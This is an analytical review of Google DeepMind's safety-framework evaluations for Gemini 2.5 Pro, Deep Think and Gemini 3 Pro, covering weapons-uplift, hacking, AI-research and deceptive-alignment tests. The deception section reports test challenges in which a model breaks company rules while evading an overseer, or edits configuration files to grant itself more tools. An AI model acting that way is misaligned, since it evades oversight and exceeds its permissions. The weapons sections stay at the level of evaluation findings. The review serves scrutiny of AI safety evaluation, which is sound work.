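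Google's open-ended questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not chemical ones, which it left to outside testers. Google summarised the testers' findings only in June. One group had specialists play attackers and use the model to plan a mission, then graded the plans for feasibility. It found the model's information often accurate but its steps too broad to enable a malicious actor. A second group found the model's answers on radiological and nuclear risks accurate but lacking the technical detail needed to act on them.

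These results support Google's verdict, and the groups that produced them chose their own methods. Google paid the groups, gave them ordinary access to the May version for several weeks, and let them turn the safety filters down or off. They did not test the final version, and Google could not have used their work on the May version for the March release.

### Automating AI research

RE-Bench has seven tasks that take a human specialist several hours, such as making a training script run faster. Google left out two that require internet access. A score of 0 matches a poor but valid starting solution, and a score of 1 matches a good solution written by the task's author.

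In the May card, the March version's average score was 0.73. Stein-Perlman noted that Google had first reported about 0.15 for the same version, then recalculated the score to allow for several attempts. The new calculation follows the method of METR, which created the benchmark, and assumes that a user with 32 hours to spend can run the model many times and keep the best result. This is closer to how an engineer would use such a model.

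Google corrected the figures but kept its original argument. For the level that requires full automation of AI research at a competitive cost, it still wrote that the model was "far from matching human performance". The same section put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance, a figure that appears to be left over from the earlier calculation. For the level that requires AI progress to accelerate substantially, for example to double its 2020–2024 rate, Google cited the model's "poor median performance". The median describes a typical single attempt, so it doesn't address the corrected score, which reflects the best of many attempts.

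In June, Google replaced the argument. It reported that the model's best runs on RE-Bench scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, but that the model stayed under the alert threshold because Google had set it above human performance. Google reasoned that RE-Bench tasks are short and require little background knowledge, so AI systems will probably match people on them long before they can do the rest of a researcher's job.

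This is a good argument that the model had not reached full automation, because matching an expert on tasks calibrated to eight hours is far from running a research programme. But readers can't test the threshold against this argument, because Google did not say what the threshold was or when it chose it. There is no evidence that Google raised the threshold after seeing the recalculated score, but doing so would have made the warning much less useful.

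The argument is much weaker for accelerating research. A model that matches experts on day-long engineering tasks might speed up their work considerably without being able to replace them. Google admitted that it had no dedicated tests for this level and answered "Likely no". The summary tables in both documents omit the "likely" and list the answer as "CCL not reached". Google might have done better to ask how much its own engineers' work had sped up, since the level is defined by the pace of AI progress.

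### Deceptive alignment

A model reaches the lower of the two deceptive alignment levels if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without safeguards, Google could not rule out it seriously undermining human control. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use details of the setting the model is running in. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight.

Google tested stealth and situational awareness separately. In one stealth challenge, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules, as long as an overseer does not notice. In one situational awareness challenge, the model has to edit configuration files to give itself access to more tools.

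The model solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges. It failed all 50 trials on eight of the situational awareness challenges. It did best on the tool-access challenge, with a success rate of 46% in the May card and 42% in June. It did better on stealth, succeeding in roughly 45% and 35% of trials on two challenges, which Google described as similar to human performance.

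This reason follows from the evidence better than those Google gave in the other three areas. The first deception level requires both situational awareness and stealth, so a model that lacks situational awareness is below it however stealthy it is. The second level requires more of both, so a model below the first is also below the second. Readers can also examine the tests, which Google had published in a separate paper by the time of the May card. They still have to accept that the 11 challenges measure the awareness that would matter in practice, and that a better setup would not have raised the scores much.

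An outside group examined how capable the May version was of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goals. The group found it about as capable of this as other models, and judged that it could not cause catastrophic harm in the runs where it schemed.

The June conclusion covers versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 17 June, but Google had run its own deception tests only on the March version. For the later versions, it still relied on the safety buffer.

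## What became of the weapons warning on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think?

On 1 August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with a warning that the model had passed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and that Google did not yet know whether it had also reached the critical level. Google added safeguards and wrote an internal safety case before the release. In November, Google wrote in its Gemini 3 Pro report that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. The report did not include the analysis behind that statement, and Google had reworded its definition of the level since August.

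### Why Deep Think got a full round of tests

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that works through several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported large gains over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, where Pro scored 21.6%. It scored 60.7%, a bronze-medal result, on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Pro scored 31.6%. The news site The Decoder reported that a slower version, which needed hours for the Olympiad problems, went only to selected mathematicians and researchers.

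Under version 2.0 of the framework, Google intended to test any of its strongest models that showed "an exceptional increase in capabilities". It decided that Deep Think was such a model, so it ran the whole set of tests again instead of relying on the safety buffer. The tests used a preliminary build with a slightly different thinking prompt and different settings for long answers. Google did not believe these differences affected the results.

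| Area | Deep Think's results | Google's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Substantial uplift" in some parts of an attack, by expert estimate | Alert threshold passed; critical level undecided |
| Hacking, key skills | 6 of 8 easy, 17 of 28 medium, 4 of 12 hard | Alert threshold passed; critical level not reached |
| Hacking, older suite | 73 of 76 easy, 13 of 13 medium, 3 of 13 hard | Critical level not reached |
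| Machine-learning research | 0.96 on average on RE-Bench | Under the alert threshold; neither critical level reached |
| Deceptive alignment | 3 of 11 on situational awareness, 1 of 4 on stealth | Neither critical level reached |

Some of the key skills scores are lower than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, but Google had since made a few of the challenges harder, so the two sets aren't comparable. Deep Think's RE-Bench average is close to the human-written solution's score of 1, while the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73. Google still judged Deep Think to be below an alert threshold, whose value it did not give, and wrote that the model "still lags human performance overall".

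### How Google arrived at the alert

Google gave Deep Think the same two kinds of weapons test as Gemini 2.5 Pro and then added a new one.

Deep Think beat every earlier Gemini model on every set of multiple-choice questions. Google shuffled the answer choices over 100 runs and averaged the results, so the scores don't depend on a single attempt. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored too high for this screen to rule out danger, so Deep Think's higher scores added little evidence.

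Specialists compared Deep Think's answers to the open-ended questions with earlier models' answers to the same prompts. The new answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, and in particular fields some were "more technically precise, potentially actionable and practically realistic". But the specialists also found that the model did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through all the key bottleneck steps. Google had used almost the same sentence to explain why it placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below the critical level, but it did not treat the finding as enough to place Deep Think there.

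The new test was a focused red-teaming exercise with 8 internal and 7 external experts. They worked through specific scenarios, covering everything an attacker with few resources would need from beginning to end. Google then asked them to estimate how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the attacker would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI, but they estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches.

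Google named these estimates, together with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for the alert. The critical level in force at the time concerned a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Of the three tests, only the survey addressed anything like that, because the experts had to compare an attacker who has the model with one who has only the web. The multiple-choice test measured knowledge and the open-ended test measured the quality of answers, but neither showed how much the model would help an attacker.

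The estimates may have been too high. Google chose the scenarios partly because earlier tests had given worrying signals there, so the exercise focused on areas where the model was likely to help most. The people using the model were experts, who can tell good answers from bad ones more easily than the low-resourced attacker in the definition. The estimates are also forecasts. Nobody in the exercise built anything, and the card includes no trial in which novices tried a laboratory task with and without Deep Think.

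The estimates may also have been too low, because an expert who already knows a procedure may underrate how much a clear explanation would help someone who doesn't. Google published neither the individual estimates nor their average, so readers cannot tell whether the 15 people roughly agreed or whether a few high estimates raised the average.

It is also unclear how much of the alert was due to the model and how much to the test. Google wrote that its evolving work with experts had improved its ability to spot significant uplift. It had described no comparable exercise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose advantage over ordinary internet search it had called "incremental". The 15 experts might have raised the alarm over that model too if they had spent the same effort on it. Google could have checked this by running the older model through the same scenarios, but it reported no such comparison.

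The outside groups that test Gemini for weapons risks were more reserved, as they had been about earlier models. In interim results, they reported that Deep Think showed better planning and specific, sometimes actionable technical ability. They also reported inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would notice, which are a real obstacle for a non-expert attacker. Google released the model before the groups had finished their work.

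The alert was easy to misread. The Decoder wrote that in practice it meant the model could "significantly aid low-resourced actors", which is close to the definition of the critical level. Google had not concluded whether the model had reached that level.

### The release and the unpublished safety case

Version 2.0 of the framework required a safety case only for a model that had reached a critical level. Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached one, so it prepared a safety case. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, the internal body that also makes release decisions, reviewed the case before launch. This was the cautious way to apply the rule, since Google could have put off the work until it had studied the model further. Google also published the warning, which no version of the framework required.

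What readers got was a description of the safeguards:

- training and filters meant to stop the model from giving answers that would materially help with a CBRN attack, combined with limits on how much anyone can use it;
- monitoring after the fact, in which an automated system flags possible misuse and people, including weapons specialists, review what it flags;
- closing or restricting the accounts of serious abusers;
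- continual attempts by red teams to break the safeguards, including with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

Google also wrote that it already protected the model's weights at security level 2 on the scale of RAND, an American research organisation. The framework recommends this level for models at the weapons threshold. Level 2 covers ordinary good practice such as access controls, authentication, secure storage and detecting suspicious activity. Google reserves levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

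The model card suggests roughly how the safety case went. Making a weapon takes a long time and many separate steps, so an attacker would have to consult the model repeatedly. At the hardest steps, filters and refusals would withhold the help that matters. Usage limits would slow down anyone who kept trying, and each further attempt would be another chance for monitoring to detect them. Because the weights are protected, nobody could steal the model and remove its safeguards.

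The argument is sensible, but each part depends on a figure Google did not publish: how often the red teams got through, what share of misuse the automated monitor misses, and how long a flagged conversation waits for a human reviewer. The monitoring runs offline, which makes it more powerful but slower, so it catches an attacker only after the model has answered. That may be enough against someone who needs many more answers, but it does much less against someone who spreads the questions over several accounts or needs the model for only one step.

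The card's safety figures concern Google's ordinary content rules. In automated tests, Deep Think's text responses broke these rules less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, by 16.3 percentage points. Such tests provide little evidence of how the model would respond to a patient adversary with a specific goal.

The security level also has a weak point. Google's rationale, in AGORA's copy of version 2.0, is that leaked weights could be "highly damaging" but low-resourced attackers are unlikely to be able to steal them. But better-equipped attackers could steal them and pass them on. Google seems to have taken this more seriously later. According to GovAI's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company raised its standard for misuse levels in April 2026 to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups.

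Google said it was withholding the details of its threat models to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to withhold part of the safety case, but not all of it. For the idea of a safety case, Google's framework refers readers to a 2025 paper. In it, Google's own researchers explain why a model without enough stealth and situational awareness could not do severe harm by scheming. They could publish that argument because the evidence behind it was harmless. For weapons, Google could have published the claims, the structure of the argument and the red teams' success rates, and redacted the biology.

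### The reversal in November

Google DeepMind addressed the warning in one sentence of the Gemini 3 Pro report, writing that it had initially been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL), but that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It placed Gemini 3 Pro below the weapons alert threshold "under the updated FSF" (the Frontier Safety Framework), but kept weapons safeguards on the model as a precaution.

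A finding can change from "cannot rule out" to "not met" only if better evidence shows that the model is below the critical level, or if the critical level itself is raised. Google did not say which happened, and both are plausible.

Better evidence was on its way, since Google had promised more detailed study in August and the outside testers had not yet finished. If the testers kept finding errors that novices could not catch, that would be a good reason to drop the warning. However, Google published version 3.0 of the framework on 22 September with a new definition of the weapons level, and nobody outside the company knows whether the analysis came before or after that date.

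The report's wording slightly suggests that Google judged Deep Think under the old definition. Google gives Deep Think's status first and writes "under the updated FSF" only afterwards, about Gemini 3 Pro, as if the earlier rules applied to Deep Think. It follows the same order for hacking. But this is an inference from the order of two sentences, and a company reviewing an old case in October or November might naturally have used the rules in force by then.

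The word "confirmed" is unhelpful because Google had not said in August, even provisionally, that Deep Think was below the level. Its results table listed "more evaluation needed" for this area and "CCL not reached" for the others.

Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some of the biology questions and about as well on the virology ones, yet fell under an alert threshold that Deep Think had passed three months before. This makes the change of rules hard to ignore, but the results don't contradict each other. Expert estimates had driven the alert in August, and Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro offered minimal uplift. Deep Think also does far more reasoning for each answer, which could matter more in a long planning exercise than in a quiz. Still, anyone comparing only the published scores would have expected Gemini 3 Pro to pass the threshold too.

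There is no Deep Think report to consult. The July 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's safety page lists only one safety report under the promise of "full results", and it covers Gemini 3 Pro.

### The levels before and after September 2025

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) changed every level for weapons, hacking and machine-learning research.

| Level | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
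|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | Significant help with scientific protocols for a "low-resourced actor", giving a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | Uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" in "reference scenarios", giving "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Cyber uplift | Significant help with high-impact attacks, giving "cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more" | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
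| Cyber autonomy | Drastically cheaper complete attacks on organisations with "a limited security posture" | No such level |
| Faster AI research | "Can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "Has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially "from historical rates" |
| Automated AI research | Fully automates "the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost" | Fully automates "the work of any team of researchers at Google", at about the same total cost |

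The two levels for deceptive alignment kept their wording, but Google now calls them illustrative and attaches no rule about acceptable risk to them.

Some of these changes make a level easier to reach. The weapons level now covers models that help moderately equipped groups, not only poorly equipped ones. For hacking, Google now compares the model with a world without generative AI instead of with the AI tools of 2024, so the same model shows a larger improvement.

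Other changes make a level harder to reach or to check. The cyber level no longer includes a factor of ten, and the research level no longer includes a factor of two or the years used for comparison. Version 3.0 also removed the word "can" from the research level, so a model must already have sped up AI progress to reach it, whereas in version 2.0 being able to do so was enough. A warning based on the new definition would therefore come late. In the automation level, "any team" may mean every team or at least one, and these are very different achievements.

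For weapons, the main change is from ability to expected harm. In its simplest form, expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, times the amount the model raises each one's chance of success, times the number of people a successful attack would kill. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten groups a year try, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance without AI, and that a success kills 1,000 people. A model that triples the chance adds 20 expected deaths a year. Under the old wording, an evaluator could call a tripled chance a "substantial increase in ability" and stop there. Under the new wording, the evaluator must also decide whether 20 expected deaths a year are "severe scale". The same model would add 2 expected deaths a year if only one group tried, or 2,000 if ten groups tried and a success would kill 100,000 people.

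Google defines the threshold by a model's capabilities, but after September 2025 a model could cross the weapons level because more people had begun to attempt attacks, or drop back below it because hospitals had better vaccines.

### Better calibration or a vaguer line

Google presented the rewording as an improvement in accuracy. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the strictest governance. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google said it now looks more directly at extra harm in the real world instead of "primarily focusing on model capability in isolation", and called the new framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

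The old levels could indeed set off alarms for models that posed little danger. Google acknowledged in version 2.0 that it had chosen them to be conservative and that it was not clear how far they would translate into actual harm. False alarms cost money, and staff may learn to ignore them. A model that explains a protocol perfectly to someone who cannot buy the materials teaches that person something but hardly increases the risk to anyone. In August, Google listed restricted tools and materials, specialised skills and the general likelihood of failure among the obstacles between a good answer and an attack. A threshold that takes account of these obstacles comes closer to measuring the harm people fear.

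The old weapons level wasn't precise either. "Significantly assist" and "substantial increase" are matters of judgement, and Google never published a number for either. The loss of precision is much clearer for hacking and AI research, where the old levels included numbers that the new ones don't.

The word "calibrated" is the problem in Google's account, because calibrating an estimate means checking it against known results, and there have been few attacks to check against. In the same Gemini 3 Pro report, Google described its estimates of harm from weapons scenarios as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". The new level aims at the right quantity, but Google has to estimate it almost entirely by expert judgement, which is also how the experts arrived at the August alert. In version 3.0, Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level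 of subjective analysis".

Watchorn and Frederiksen, two board members of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, are much more critical of the change, which they describe as a problem of "moving goalposts". They compare the old and new cyber levels and argue that Gemini 3 Pro may have reached the old one, and that Google reclassified the risk without reducing it. They write that because Google controls the thresholds, definitions and tests, outsiders "cannot distinguish genuine safety improvements from reclassification".

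Their factual claim is weaker than their general one. Gemini 3 Pro's strong results on Google's older hacking challenges do not establish a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, so the evidence supports only "may have reached". They also offer no evidence that Google changed the wording to get a particular model through. Version 3.0 appeared two months before Gemini 3 Pro, and the changes do not all go in the same direction. But their general point does not depend on Google having acted in bad faith, because Google could have reported Gemini 3 Pro's position under both sets of definitions and reported it only under the new one.

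The weapons case offers them evidence they did not use. Google's verdict on Deep Think went from undecided to not reached while the definition was changing, although the model stayed the same. The case also supports Google, which kept its weapons safeguards on the next model even though that model had passed no threshold. If Google had wanted a looser rule in order to drop the safeguards, it would probably have dropped them. The formal requirement for a safety case did lapse.

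In *Gemini 3*, the critic thezvi calls the Gemini 3 Pro report "highly frustrating to read" because Google withholds key information or makes it hard to understand, but he does not believe the model poses a frontier safety problem. The same may well be true of Deep Think. Quite possibly, it never came near giving a novice a usable weapon, and the November sentence is true.

Google has since added a lower threshold for weapons, a "tracked capability level", in version 3.1 of the framework. The GovAI reviewer points out that this level differs from the critical level only in concerning "significant" rather than "severe" harm, and that Google does not explain where one ends and the other begins. A model like Deep Think might now fall between the two levels, but nobody outside Google could predict whether it would.

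### What would decide between the readings

The most useful details Google could publish are the date of the "subsequent analysis" and the definition it applied. If Google's staff cleared Deep Think under the February wording, the rewording had nothing to do with the reversal, and the accusation that Google changed its standard to clear this model is wrong. Google could publish both details in one sentence without helping an attacker.

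If Google used the September wording, we also need to know whether Deep Think would have passed or failed under the old one. Google has the August results, the experts' estimates and whatever the outside testers found later, so it could judge both Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro under both definitions. If each model got the same verdict under both, that would suggest the new wording describes the old threshold more accurately. If the models came out above the old threshold and below the new one, Google would have raised its threshold and would need to defend that openly, though it might have a good defence.

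A figure or range for "severe scale", in deaths or money, would be nearly as useful. It would show whether Google had a definite threshold, particularly if Google had set it before seeing a model's results. The spread of the 15 experts' estimates before and after the further study would also help. If most of them lowered their estimates after seeing more of the model's mistakes, that would explain the reversal.

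Trials with people would test the calibration. If novices with Deep Think did no better at laboratory tasks than novices with a search engine, the experts overestimated the risk in August, and the new framework's lower level of alarm would look justified. If the novices with Deep Think did much better, the August warning was right. Google wrote in November that it was investing in such trials, and it cited early results from one that included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Deep Think.

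Some of this evidence is too dangerous to publish, but an outside reviewer could read it in confidence and state publicly whether the conclusion follows. Version 3.0 allows for outside involvement "where appropriate", and the GovAI reviewer complained that in version 3.1 Google never specifies when outsiders are involved or what they can see. In its November report, Google did not say whether anyone outside the company had read either the August safety case or the analysis that replaced it.

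## What supported the conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro gives little help with weapons?

In November 2025 Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro's answers about weapons were mostly accurate, but too vague or too easy to find elsewhere to do much more than save an attacker time. It relied mainly on experts' judgement, but didn't publish their scores or say how many experts took part. It also cited a laboratory trial without giving the results. The trial's organisers published them in February 2026. Novices with AI did no better on the main measure than novices with only the internet, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and it tested older models.

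### The report and its rule for doubtful cases

The 25-page Gemini 3 Pro report begins with Google DeepMind's threat models and its method of assessing risk, followed by a summary table and a section on each of five areas: weapons, hacking, manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment. Each section first quotes the critical level and states whether the model has reached it, then describes Google DeepMind's tests, the results and the outside testing. The last pages cover safeguards, the setup of the hacking tests, and signs that the model recognised when it was in a test.

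The summary table gives the key results and verdict for each area. The rows for hacking and misalignment include scores, but the weapons row has only a description. It says the model "provides accurate and occasionally actionable information", but generally not new, complete or detailed enough to make attackers with low to medium resources significantly more capable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has the same table. It also states in one sentence that the frontier safety results in Deep Think mode, in which the model reasons for longer, were "consistent with" the original assessment. Readers might have expected more detail, since the weapons warning in August had concerned the previous Deep Think model.

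Google allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. It has a separate label for models that it "cannot rule out" being at a capability level, so "not reached" should mean that it could rule this out. But Google's summary of the weapons evidence was that its results "do not show evidence" of enough uplift to cause severe harm. That rules out the level only if the tests would probably have detected such uplift.

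Google ran the full set of weapons tests on a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. It did limited extra testing on the final version and found no reason to repeat the full set. It did not describe the extra tests.

### Multiple-choice questions

Google again used external sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry as a first screen. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a benchmark for biology research, with a notable gain over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on questions about cloning (joining pieces of DNA). Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test did not change significantly. That test has 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research, some with photographs, according to *Latest from the FMF*, a post by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped to found.

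Google published a chart of the scores but, as before, did not say what score would have worried it. The flat virology result is not reassuring, because Reed and colleagues had already found Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly level with human experts or ahead of them on such tests. Google doesn't seem to have given the scores in its chart much weight, since it left them out when it listed the results behind its conclusion.

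### Open-ended questions

For the open-ended questions, Google wrote prompts about attackers with a wide range of resources, equipment and aims. Some prompts were single questions and others were fixed series of questions. Reviewers then looked for signs that the answers would help an attacker more than existing sources would.

According to the Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework report, the model's answers were generally accurate but contained little that was not already on the web. They also lacked the detail that attackers with low to medium resources would need to act on them. The help the model did give was mostly in saving time, and Google judged that this was not enough to add expected harm at severe scale.

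Google did not publish the number of questions, the reviewers' backgrounds, the scoring method or how often reviewers disagreed. It could have published all of these without revealing the questions. It also did not say whether the model had its safety training and filters during these tests. That matters because a vague answer may come from a lack of knowledge or from training to hold back. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro tests, outside groups could turn the filters down or off.

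### Expert red-teaming against the internet

In the red-teaming exercise, experts wrote detailed attack scenarios and divided them into stages. For each stage, they had a short summary of what someone could find using only the internet. They then tried to get the model to provide something that would help a specified attacker more than what was in the summary.

Testing found minimal uplift in all four areas. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the benefit was largely limited to faster gathering of public information, because the answers lacked practical detail, correct sequences of steps or step-by-step instructions. For nuclear weapons, the answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that was not on the web, so Google's conclusion there depends entirely on the information already being available.

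The comparison with the internet is the right kind of test, and Google had not described one this systematic for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the result depends on the baseline. If an expert writes the summary, it contains what an expert would find, recognise and put together from scattered sources. A novice with a search engine might find half of that, so a model that supplied the rest would help the novice but score as adding nothing. As with Deep Think, the test could also overstate the help novices would get, because experts get more out of a model than novices would.

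Google left out the number of experts, the scenarios, the results for each stage and any estimate of how much the attacker's chances would improve. In August it had given the number of experts for Deep Think.

### Outside testers

Google also asked specialist groups to test the model with methods they chose themselves. For chemical and biological risks, one group ran scenario-based red-teaming and found that the model may save time for technically trained users, but gave less trained users "minimal and sometimes negative utility". Wrong or incomplete advice can waste more of a novice's time than it saves.

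For radiological and nuclear risks, testers rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate" on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic, but thought its answers were too incomplete to give significant uplift. Google called this "consistent with internal evaluations", but its own experts had found minimal uplift. The two ratings may measure different things, because a model could have moderate potential for misuse in general and still give little help to a poorly equipped group. Google did not define the testers' categories, so readers cannot tell whether the results agree.

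Google did not name the testers, describe their access to the model or link to any of their reports. The claim that their results agreed with Google's own is therefore Google's summary of their work.

### The argument, with its unstated steps

Google never set out the whole argument in one place, but it can be put together as follows:

1. A model reaches the level only if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale.
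2. Such attackers usually fail because they lack detailed practical knowledge or information that is hard to find.
3. Gemini 3 Pro's answers are mostly accurate, but they lack that detail or repeat what is on the web.
4. The model therefore speeds attackers up without getting them past the points where they would fail.
5. Greater speed alone does not add expected harm at severe scale.
6. The model is therefore below the level.

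Google stated the definition, its findings about the model's answers, and its conclusion, but left readers to infer why attackers fail and why speed matters so little. The assumptions behind both points are reasonable, because laboratory work involves skills that people learn by doing, and someone who cannot keep cells alive gains little from reading the protocol sooner.

The blogger thezvi accepted that the model's lack of hands-on knowledge may protect the public for now. But he objected that Google has no good plan for noticing when models start to supply that knowledge, and assumes the change will be gradual and show up in its tests.

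### Can saved time matter?

The assumption that speeding up an attacker adds little harm is wrong if the attacker sometimes succeeds without help. In an invented example, an attacker has twelve months, needs four months for each attempt and succeeds in 2% of attempts. Three attempts give a 5.9% chance of at least one success. If a model halves the time per attempt, the attacker can make six, and the chance rises to 11.4%. The risk almost doubles even if all the information the model provides was already on the web.

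If the attacker has no chance of completing some stage, more attempts make no difference. Saving time also matters less if it affects only a small part of the work. Google found that the savings came from gathering and combining public information, which may be a small part of a project that includes months of laboratory work. But Google did not estimate the time saved, in weeks or as a share of the project, so readers cannot tell how much the savings matter.

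Google also treats groups defined by resources and groups defined by technical training as if they were the same. The critical level concerns attackers with few or moderate resources, while the outside testers compared people with more and less technical training. A graduate student in biology may have little money but a lot of training. The testers found that the model could save such people time, and people with this training are also the most likely to succeed on a given attempt. Google did not say whether its attack scenarios included anyone like this.

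### Who decided that the help was insufficient?

Google called the conclusion a "holistic, expert-led decision". It did not name the experts or their fields, say whether any came from outside the company, or report any dissent. Google then approved the launch through its internal decision-making processes. For Deep Think, it had named the council that reviewed the safety case.

Specialists in biology or chemistry can judge whether an answer is detailed enough to follow, but they are less able to judge whether a time saving adds "severe" harm, because that depends on more than the answers. Google used its own rough estimates of harm to decide which scenarios to study first, but did not publish them. It also gave no figure for "severe", so an evaluator who thought a small increase in a very bad outcome was enough could reach the opposite verdict from the same test results.

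### Is the Panoplia trial the one published in February 2026?

Google's remaining evidence was preliminary results from a randomised controlled trial, in which participants are assigned by chance to receive the help being tested or not. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, which the Frontier Model Forum co-funded and coordinated, to measure how much AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with physical laboratory work. Google called the results "a useful signal" but did not publish them or describe what they showed.

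The trial Google describes is almost certainly the one Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which appears to be Panoplia under a new name. Panoplia Laboratories and Active Site list the same tax number on their donation pages. Hong and colleagues keep the trial's registration files on Panoplia's website and name the Frontier Model Forum as a funder. The design also matches Google's description, with novices as participants, a comparison group that had only the internet, and Gemini 2.5 among the models.

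Google may not have been free to publish the results in November. The Frontier Model Forum had announced that independent experts in biosafety and national security would review all findings before publication and decide when to release them. Google could perhaps still have asked permission to describe the general direction of the early results.

### What happened in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone, with equipment and goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

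The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The rounded task figures come from Active Site's general-audience summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
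| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or raised them to more than two and a half times what they were. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

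The AI group did slightly better on other measures. They grew cells successfully about six days earlier, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they added after seeing the low completion rates, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

### What the trial does for Google's inference

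The trial supports Google's view that good answers don't easily turn into practical success. The models scored well on biology benchmarks, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping them. The results also fit Google's finding that the models help mostly by saving time. Active Site concluded with some confidence that the models had no large effect on whether participants completed the whole sequence.

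Expert judgement, on which Google's verdict mostly depends, was less accurate. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that novices would succeed at rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help. If Google's experts tend to err in the same direction, their finding of minimal uplift is reassuring. But this is only one comparison, and those forecasters were predicting a trial's results, whereas Google's experts were assessing a model's answers.

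The trial gives weaker support to the claim that speed is harmless. Five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks, so lack of skill made success unlikely for novices but not impossible, and the extra attempts that speed allows can matter. A real attacker would face more obstacles, since Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one project. They warned against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

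The trial is also weak evidence about Gemini 3 Pro in particular. Gemini 2.5 produced about a third of the text the participants got from AI, and the researchers did not test it separately from its competitors. The trial covered only biology, so it is not evidence about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its participants were novices, while the critical level also covers moderately equipped groups.

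The DNA assembly results are the hardest to apply to the newer model. The AI group did slightly worse than the internet group on that task, and Hong and colleagues reported that the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Gemini 3 Pro improved notably on Google's multiple-choice tests of cloning, which is the same kind of work. A model that scores better on a test might not help a novice more in the lab. But if wrong answers held the AI group back, a newer model that gives fewer of them could produce a different result. Google reported no trial in which novices used Gemini 3 Pro.

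## Did the Gemini 3 Pro hacking tests show that the critical level was not reached?

The tests gave fairly good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out a complex cyber attack by itself, but much weaker evidence about how far it could help a person carry one out, which is what the critical level concerns. The model solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's key skills benchmark, which put it above the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate complete attacks, which Google took as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

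### From real attacks to test challenges

Google's main concern is that AI could make cyberattacks cheaper. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in a post on 2 April that advanced models could automate and speed up attacks, lowering attackers' costs and raising the risk of attacks on a larger scale. The most damaging attacks take skilled people months of work, and that expense has kept most criminals from attempting them.

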